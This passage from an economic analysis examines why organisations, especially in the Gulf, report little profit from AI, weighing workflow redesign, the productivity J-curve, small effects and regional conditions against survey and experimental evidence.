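High performers were also more than twice as likely as others to devote over 15% of their technology budget to AI. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey report, argues that budget alone doesn't explain their advantage. She may be right, but the report does not compare high performers with others that spent the same amount. Companies that already make money from AI can also afford to spend more on it.

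Three-quarters of the 92 high performers (about 69) and one-quarter of the other 1,429 organisations (about 357) had redesigned workflows. Only about one in six of these roughly 426 organisations was a high performer, compared with about one in 50 of those that hadn't redesigned workflows. The difference is large, but a company that redesigns its workflows because of this survey would probably still miss the 5% threshold.

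Alatovic and colleagues cite March 2024 McKinsey research on central AI teams in financial services. About 70% of organisations with a centralised approach had put pilots into production, compared with about 30% of those with a decentralised one. The research predates most current AI agents, and a pilot can reach production without making a profit. A bank might also create a central team because it already has several promising pilots and needs someone to run them.

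### A randomised experiment with start-ups

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 515 young companies in an online training programme run by the business school INSEAD. The experiment tested whether companies fail to gain from AI because they don't know where in their work to use it, which the paper calls the mapping problem.

According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, all the companies received access to advanced AI models, about $25,000 each in computing credits and tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed only in the content of a weekly 60-minute workshop. In the control group, 260 companies studied standard topics for entrepreneurs, such as how to define a customer and test an idea. The 255 companies in the treated group studied how other companies had reorganised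 their work around AI.

One of the cases was FazeShift, a start-up that automates the collection of customer payments. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes the usual process as eight steps in which clerks move information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift's AI collects the data, matches payments and sends the messages itself, instead of just helping clerks write emails faster. People handle only the cases it flags. The founders in the treated group saw diagrams of such processes before and after AI.

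| Outcome | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1 per company) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated companies didn't hold more meetings with customers or investors than the control group did.

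Because a computer assigned the companies at random, earlier success and better management should have been about equally common in both groups. It also balanced the groups by continent, company progress and existing use of AI. The result is therefore much better evidence of cause and effect than either McKinsey survey. It suggests that learning where to use AI can matter a lot even when companies already have the tools and know how to use them.

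The revenue figure needs more care because Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed revenue as a secondary outcome when they registered the trial as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the company was still operating six months after the programme. They published the paper in March 2026, less than six months after the workshops ended in October 2025, so the results could not yet include survival.

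Revenue gains were also largest among the most successful companies, from the 90th percentile upwards. Suppose that ten companies in each group earn $1,000 each, except that one treated company earns $10,000. The treated group's total is then 1.9 times as high, although nine of its ten companies gained nothing. The real gains were less lopsided than this, but a typical company probably gained less than the overall figure of 1.9 times. Early sales were also small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the programme.

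The experiment measured revenue rather than profit, so it can't show how many companies would have passed McKinsey's earnings test. The treatment group's workshops also encouraged founders to use AI throughout the company, which might have led them to report more uses. And the case studies may have taught some founders lessons about business strategy that would have helped even without AI.

The main difficulty in applying these results to a Gulf bank or ministry is that the companies studied had a median of four people. A team that small can quickly agree on a new way of working, and it has few old records to repair and no large workforce to persuade. The experiment supports McKinsey's advice on workflow redesign but leaves open whether large organisations need central AI teams, new data platforms or formal change management. It also can't show how much tools and technical training contributed,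 because both groups received them.

### Evidence from larger companies

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised tests at a large online retail platform. In 2023 and 2024 the platform added generative AI to seven areas of its work, including customer service, advertising and services for sellers. Sales rose in most of them, but the effect ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%. Gains were larger where AI added more to what the platform was already doing.

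All seven areas belonged to the same company, so differences between companies in leadership or overall data strategy can't explain the range. The choice of where to use AI seems to have mattered a lot. A company with excellent search software might gain little from adding AI to it, however good its change management.

The effect of broader investment is harder to isolate. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, uses data on more than 12,000 EU and US firms. It estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% in the short run, with the largest gains in medium and large firms. Because firms that chose to adopt AI may have had other advantages, the researchers used adoption rates among similar US firms to estimate the effect in Europe.

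The paper also finds that investment in software, data and staff training helps firms gain more from AI, which fits McKinsey's argument. But the comparison with American firms addresses the decision to adopt AI, not the decision to invest in data or training. Better-run firms may have invested more in both and would have gained more from AI anyway.

Trials of training and support don't yet provide the missing evidence. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of two ways of teaching 388 employees at the retailer Gap Inc. to work with AI. The trial took place within a single day and measured outcomes such as the quality of the documents employees wrote, so it can't show an effect on earnings. A London trial offered small retail and hospitality firms help with adopting AI, but too few took part for a reliable answer, as Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha explain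 in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs* describes a trial in which some small firms receive help with implementation after a half-day workshop. That would be a more direct test, but the trial's registration, *AI Adoption*, gives an end date of December 2027.

### What a Gulf board could fund

The disagreement about cause affects what a board should spend money on first. If missing capabilities hold AI back, a bank with $5 million might first build a data platform and a central team, then expect many AI tools to become profitable. If the main difficulty is finding the right uses, the bank would do better to spend perhaps $500,000 testing ten tools and keep the rest of the money until it knew what the successful ones needed.

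A bank that tests AI tools without decent data or support may abandon one that would have worked with them. A bank that builds the platform first may find no profitable use for it, which would be a much more expensive mistake. On present evidence, small tests and workflow redesign look like the better place to start, unless poor data already blocks a use that the board has good reason to think would be profitable.

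The bank can also learn from the failures if it records why each test failed. If six of the ten tools fail because customer records are incomplete, the case for the data platform is strong. If staff have good data but ignore the tools, the money is better spent on change management. If they use the tools as intended and costs don't fall, neither investment is likely to help, and the bank should look for other uses.

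The bank could test McKinsey's advice on change management. Suppose it gives one of its successful tools to 40 branches and picks 20 of them at random to receive extra training and support, at $15,000 a branch. If those 20 save an average of $25,000 more per branch than the others in the first year, the support is worth extending. If they save only $5,000 more, the board would need evidence that the benefit will last at least three years before paying for it elsewhere.

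## Delay, small effects and Gulf conditions as explanations

A board that judges its AI projects after a year may be judging them too early. The organisations in the Gulf survey may also have gained too little from AI for the gains to show in their earnings, or faced obstacles particular to the region. These explanations can all be partly true, and none rules out a lack of staff, data or change management as a cause.

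### Delay

Delay could explain the survey finding if three things are true: companies have to train staff, prepare data and reorganise work before AI produces gains, they count most of that spending as an immediate cost, and many Gulf organisations were still at this stage in 2025. Few organisations would then have reported large gains that year, even if most of their projects eventually succeed.

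*The Productivity J-Curve*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives the best-known version of this argument, which concerns general purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. These technologies are useful in many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions, but companies often need years to reorganise around them. Factory owners, for example, took a generation to work out new layouts for electric power. McKinsey has made the same comparison, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. Many factories first replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and left the machines where they were. The larger gains came when small motors let managers rearrange the machines.

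Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to use machine learning and take orders online. While its staff write the ordering software and teach customers to use it, they can't make goods for sale. The company gains valuable skills and routines, but its balance sheet leaves them out, so its productivity (output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs) seems to fall. Later, the skills and routines help produce goods but aren't counted as inputs, so the company looks more productive than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

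The paper also gives a formula for the error. In words, for one type of investment:

*true productivity growth − measured growth = H × S × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)*

H is the hidden investment, including the cost of disruption, that goes with each dollar of visible investment, and S is visible investment as a share of output. Suppose companies spend $2 on training and reorganisation for every $1 of AI equipment, and spending on the equipment equals 1% of output. If investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 1% × 20%, or 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the capital stock grows by 15%, measured growth is too high by 0.2 percentage points. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

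The effect seems to have been large for computers. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. A revised summary of the working paper describes AI's effects at that time as "small but growing".

Company earnings can follow a similar curve, because a company usually deducts spending on training and reorganisation from the current year's profit. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year without AI and starts an AI programme with these costs and gains, in millions of dollars:

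| Year | Cost | Gain | Net result | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

A survey in year two would find no value because the programme would still be losing money. In year three, AI would supply about 5.7% of the company's earnings, enough to pass McKinsey's earnings test.

Part of the dip comes from the accounting. If the company spread its total cost of $12 million evenly over the four years, its net results would be −$2 million, $0, $4 million and $6 million. It would still make no profit in the first two years, because most of the gains come later.

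A programme that never pays off can look the same in year two. With gains of 1, 3, 3 and 3, the net results would be −5, −1, 2 and 2, a total loss of $2 million over four years. Researchers can't distinguish the two programmes from one survey, so the delay argument needs evidence that follows companies over time.

### Evidence of an early dip

The most detailed evidence comes from American factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), surveying manufacturers about 2017 and 2021 and comparing the answers with data on the factories' performance. At first, factories that used more AI did worse, with productivity 1.33% lower for each increase of one standard deviation in the paper's index of AI use.

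A second method, designed to separate the effect of AI from other differences between factories, gave a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the skills for it, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. Profits also fell, stocks of unfinished goods rose and factories cut jobs, so the dip reflected real losses as well as measurement problems.

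Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older factories accounted for much of the early loss, and about half of their loss was linked to giving up management practices that had worked well.

However, the later growth was measured only in factories that survived, so it leaves out any that adopted AI, lost money and closed. The data also don't show when each factory adopted AI or how long it took to recover. Because the surveys covered 2017 and 2021, the AI was mostly older than today's generative tools, which a bank can introduce without rebuilding a production line.

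*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) uses company accounts from a wider range of industries. Rice and Guerrini searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, for signs that a company was using AI. The full data cover 13,331 listed companies from 2010 to 2025. The main comparison matches 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted AI.

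| Outcome after adoption, compared with matched companies | Before the last quarter of 2022 | From the last quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue growth | 1.8 points lower | No clear difference |
| Annual growth in revenue per employee | 1.4 points lower | 1.6 points higher (weak evidence) |
| Annual employment growth | No clear difference | 0.7 points lower |
| Profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | No clear difference | 2.2 points higher (weak evidence) |

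The table splits the results at the release of ChatGPT. Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier results as the dip in a J-curve and the later ones as the first signs of recovery. But the split is by date rather than by time since adoption. A company that adopted AI in early 2020 counts in the first column for its first 11 quarters and in the second for the next two, while one that adopted it in late 2023 counts only in the second. The improvement could therefore come from better technology rather than from more time since adoption. The profit result is even weaker evidence, because the margins of adopters and other companies had already begun to diverge before adoption.

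The Gulf survey has no information on when organisations started using AI. If the rise in use from 62% in 2023 to 84% in 2025 is roughly right, about a quarter of the users had started within the previous two years. Delay could easily explain why these newer users had little to report. It is a less convincing explanation for the other three-quarters, although many of them may also have had newer generative AI projects.

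### Time savings and small effects

AI may also help individuals without raising company profits much, however long the company waits. On this view, AI speeds up parts of many jobs, but staff spend some of the time saved checking its output and some on work that brings in no money. The remaining gain to the company is usually well below 5% of earnings.

Workers do report large time savings, and 80% of AI users told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had made them more productive. More than half of the Gulf respondents to BCG's 2025 employee survey said AI saved them over an hour a day. In BCG's 2026 survey, 58% of frontline workers and 67% of managers and leaders in four Gulf countries reported saving at least eight hours a week (Dayanand, 2026, *GCC Workers Say AI Could Do Half Their Jobs Within Three Years*).

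If companies turned all this saved time into profit, the effect would be easy to see. A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, who each cost $40,000 a year, and earns $20 million a year. If 58% of the employees save eight hours of a 40-hour week, the company gains the equivalent of 116 full-time employees, worth about $4.6 million a year, or 23% of its earnings.

Several things can reduce that figure. The Next Web cites research by the software company Workday which found that checking and correcting AI output used up 37% to 40% of the time saved. Deducting 40% leaves $2.8 million. If the company can use only a quarter of the remaining time to cut costs or sell more, the gain is about $700,000. Subtracting $300,000 for AI licences leaves $400,000, which is 2% of earnings, even though most employees save a full day each week.

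How companies use the time therefore matters a great deal. Worldwide, 66% of the frontline employees in BCG's 2026 survey received little or no guidance on where to redirect it, Dayanand reports. In the 2025 Gulf survey, many employees used it for extra tasks, professional development or building relationships with colleagues. These may eventually benefit the company, but a respondent asked about this year's profit would have little reason to include them.

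The estimates may also be too high, since employees rarely time the same task with and without AI. Rice and Guerrini do cite experiments that found increases of 15% in customer support and 26% in the number of coding tasks completed. But Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that participants in such studies are often trained and prompted to use AI, and that the studies usually concern narrow, well-defined tasks. A typical employee does many other things in a week.

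### What studies of whole firms find

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent survey evidence. Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and a university ran the Australian one. The American and British surveys recruited executives by telephone to confirm their identities, and did not pay them. This sample is much better than McKinsey's for estimating what happens in ordinary firms.

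Although 69% of the firms surveyed used AI, 89% of executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The other 11% reported an effect of any size, so this figure is not comparable with McKinsey's 11%. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, how AI had affected their firms in 2025. When the question did not tie productivity to revenue, the executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average. Their estimates of AI's effect on revenue and staff numbers implied an increase of 0.6%, a third as much.

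*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that about 70% of some 6,000 firms used AI, but only 7% made significant use of it. On average, users and non-users had no statistically significant difference in productivity. AI users in information technology and research were more likely than non-users to report higher productivity.

| Study | Where | Source of the result | Effect on productivity |
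|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries | Executives' estimates over three years | 0.29% higher |
| Baslandze and colleagues | United States | Executives' estimates for 2025 | 1.8% higher when asked directly, 0.6% from revenue and staffing |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area | Firms' answers about turnover and employment | No significant average difference |
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | European Union, with US firms for comparison | Survey answers matched with company accounts | 4% higher |

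Suppose a company has $100 million in sales, a $30 million payroll and $10 million in earnings. If AI raises productivity by 0.29% and the company makes the same sales with correspondingly fewer staff, it saves $87,000, or 0.9% of its earnings. It would need a productivity gain of about 1.7% to increase its earnings by 5%, assuming the AI cost nothing.

The 4% estimate is harder to reconcile with small effects, because the same company would save $1.2 million, well over the threshold. But not all of such a gain goes to the owners. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* finds higher wages at firms that adopted AI and attributes the productivity gain to capital deepening (more equipment or software per worker), and the company has to pay for both the higher wages and the added capital.

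Many companies also spend too little on AI to expect a large return. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had revenue of $46 million, and median planned AI spending for 2026 was $35,000. If a firm with that revenue and AI budget kept 10% of its revenue as profit, AI would have to bring in $230,000, more than six times its cost, to reach 5% of earnings. A very good investment could fall far short of that. Gulf organisations in McKinsey's survey may have spent much more, but McKinsey didn't publish the amounts.

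Some of this evidence also supports delay as an explanation. The 1.8% gain that American executives perceived in 2025 equals the gain that their revenue and staffing forecasts implied for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the benefits of AI in one year may reach revenue in the next. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives who overestimated AI's effect in 2025 could be making the same mistake about 2026.

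### More scaling without more earnings

McKinsey's worldwide surveys help test both explanations. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of AI users scaling it rose from 38% to 44%, while the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to EBIT went from 39% to 37%, which Tinkoff and colleagues treat as no change.

If both samples were random, the rise in scaling would probably not be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of organisations reporting an EBIT contribution would run from about −5 to +1 percentage points, so any real increase would probably be small. If half of the additional organisations scaling AI had started to report a contribution, the share would have risen by about three points, which is above that range.

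Delay can explain this if the additional organisations were still in their first or second year. It is a less convincing explanation for those already scaling AI in 2025, because some of them should have moved from the loss-making years into profit by mid-2026, raising the share even if the newcomers had no gains to report. If the timing in the four-year example is typical, organisations that began scaling in mid-2025 should report gains by mid-2028. If the share reporting any contribution is still about 37% then, delay will be a poor explanation.

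Small effects fit the flat result better, but not perfectly. The question covers any contribution, so even a tiny gain at an organisation that has just started scaling AI should count. However, respondents may report a contribution only when it is large enough to notice in the accounts.

Some of the newly scaling organisations may also have been in the 39% already. Only about 33% of all organisations were scaling AI in 2025, so some must have credited AI with a contribution while they were still piloting or experimenting. If AI's contribution at one of them grew from 1% to 4% of EBIT, neither the 37% nor the 6% share of high performers would change. Total earnings from AI could therefore have risen without changing these figures.

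About four in ten respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, and most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. If supply chain management accounts for 5% of a company's costs, a 10% saving there reduces total costs by 0.5%.

AI models and agents have become much more capable since the Gulf fieldwork in August and September 2025, so studies of earlier years may understate what AI can do now. The three-year period covered by Yotzov and colleagues began around the time ChatGPT was released. Executives in that survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they reported for the previous three. American executives expected about 2.3%. In the example above, 1.4% would be worth 4.2% of earnings and 2.3% would be worth 6.9%, so such gains could move many companies across McKinsey's threshold.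 But 60% of executives in the four countries expected no effect on productivity.

Agents can also produce some savings quickly. In the 2026 worldwide survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A company that avoids buying a $200,000 licence saves the money immediately, although its engineers have to maintain the replacement.

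Better agents don't guarantee a rapid rise in earnings. When McKinsey ran that survey in May and June 2026, no more than about 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function. More capable systems can also cost more to run. Michael Chui of McKinsey notes that organisations' use of tokens (small units of text that a model reads or writes) has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. A company that rebuilds its processes around agents may also go through another expensive period of adjustment.

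Stronger models make the low earnings reported in 2025 a poor guide to 2028, especially for companies that use agents to do whole tasks. Small effects are the better supported explanation for the 2025 result, because several surveys with different methods find them. Delay probably contributed, but nobody has followed the Gulf organisations long enough to show how much.

### Gulf conditions

McKinsey's surveys don't show that the Gulf does worse with AI than the world as a whole, so there may be no regional shortfall to explain. Low pay, state ownership, language and data rules could still make AI less profitable there than elsewhere, but the arguments below are mostly conjecture about how much each condition matters.

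Gulf employers rely heavily on migrant workers, many of them on low pay, and automation saves less money when labour is cheap. Suppose an AI tool costs $1,000 a year per clerk and saves a tenth of each clerk's time. An employer that pays each clerk $50,000 a year saves $5,000 in wages, a net gain of $4,000 per clerk. An employer that pays $8,000 saves only $800, a net loss of $200.

This arithmetic is sound, but it applies only where the purpose of AI is to save labour. A bank that uses AI to stop fraud gains the same amount whatever it pays its clerks. In the Gulf survey, AI use was most common in service operations and in marketing and sales, not in the manual jobs where many low-paid migrants work. Low pay also makes it cheaper to have people check AI output. The idea that cheap labour has reduced AI profits in the Gulf as a whole is conjecture.

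Industry mix might matter more than pay. The British executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 2.8% over three years in information and communications, and by much less in construction. An economy with a lot of construction might therefore gain less from AI even if its builders were well paid. Industry mix would explain a difference between the Gulf and other regions only if their samples had different shares of each industry.

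State-owned organisations may have goals other than profit. A utility, for example, might use AI to halve the time it takes to connect a new home, but keep all its staff because the government wants to protect citizens' jobs. The public would benefit, but the utility's earnings might not change.

Some large state-controlled companies clearly care about financial returns. Aramco puts a dollar value on its gains from AI, and ADNOC has done so too. Both are unusually large and closely watched, so they aren't good evidence of how state-owned organisations behave in general. In the euro area, Ferrando and colleagues found that listed firms and those backed by venture capital were among the most advanced AI users, while family-owned firms were more often non-users or infrequent users. Ownership may therefore matter, but this finding isn't evidence about state ownership in particular. Apart from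 the small effect of ministries, which have no earnings, the idea that state ownership lowers the Gulf's 11% is conjecture. McKinsey could test it by publishing the share of value realizers among state-owned and private organisations.

Using AI in Arabic could cost more if models make more mistakes in it than in English, particularly in regional dialects. A phone company might then have to assign more people to check its customer-service chatbot, or collect and label its own recordings. Rules that keep certain data in the country could limit a company's choice of AI suppliers or force it to pay for local computing.

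The available evidence on these costs comes from a supplier of AI tools and points the other way. In *Autonomous AI agents to drive enterprise ROI across Gulf businesses* (Alagos, 2026), Alex Rutter, an AI executive at Google Cloud, said that Gulf companies were using AI to adapt marketing material to local languages and cultures for much less than traditional agencies charge. He also said that Google's tools could connect to a company's existing data without moving it. The article gives no figures, and leaving stored data in place might not satisfy a rule about where a model may process it.

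Organisations outside the Gulf also have concerns about data. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 36% of the American firms that had not invested in AI gave privacy as a reason. Data, privacy and ethical concerns were also among the main barriers in the euro area. It is therefore also conjecture that Arabic or data-location rules have made AI less profitable for Gulf organisations than for others.

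The Gulf could still have disadvantages that don't show up in the overall comparison, if it has advantages that offset them. In BCG's 2026 survey, 58% of Gulf frontline workers reported saving at least eight hours a week, while 42% of regular AI users among frontline workers worldwide reported saving a full working day or more. If Gulf employees do save more time but their employers earn no more from it, each hour saved may be worth less in the Gulf, and low pay would be an obvious reason.

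BCG's figures can't settle this, because they cover slightly different groups and rely on employees' own estimates. A better test would compare Gulf companies with companies elsewhere of the same size and industry that had used the same AI tool for the same length of time. If both groups saved as many hours but the Gulf companies earned less from them, the shortfall would be specific to the Gulf.
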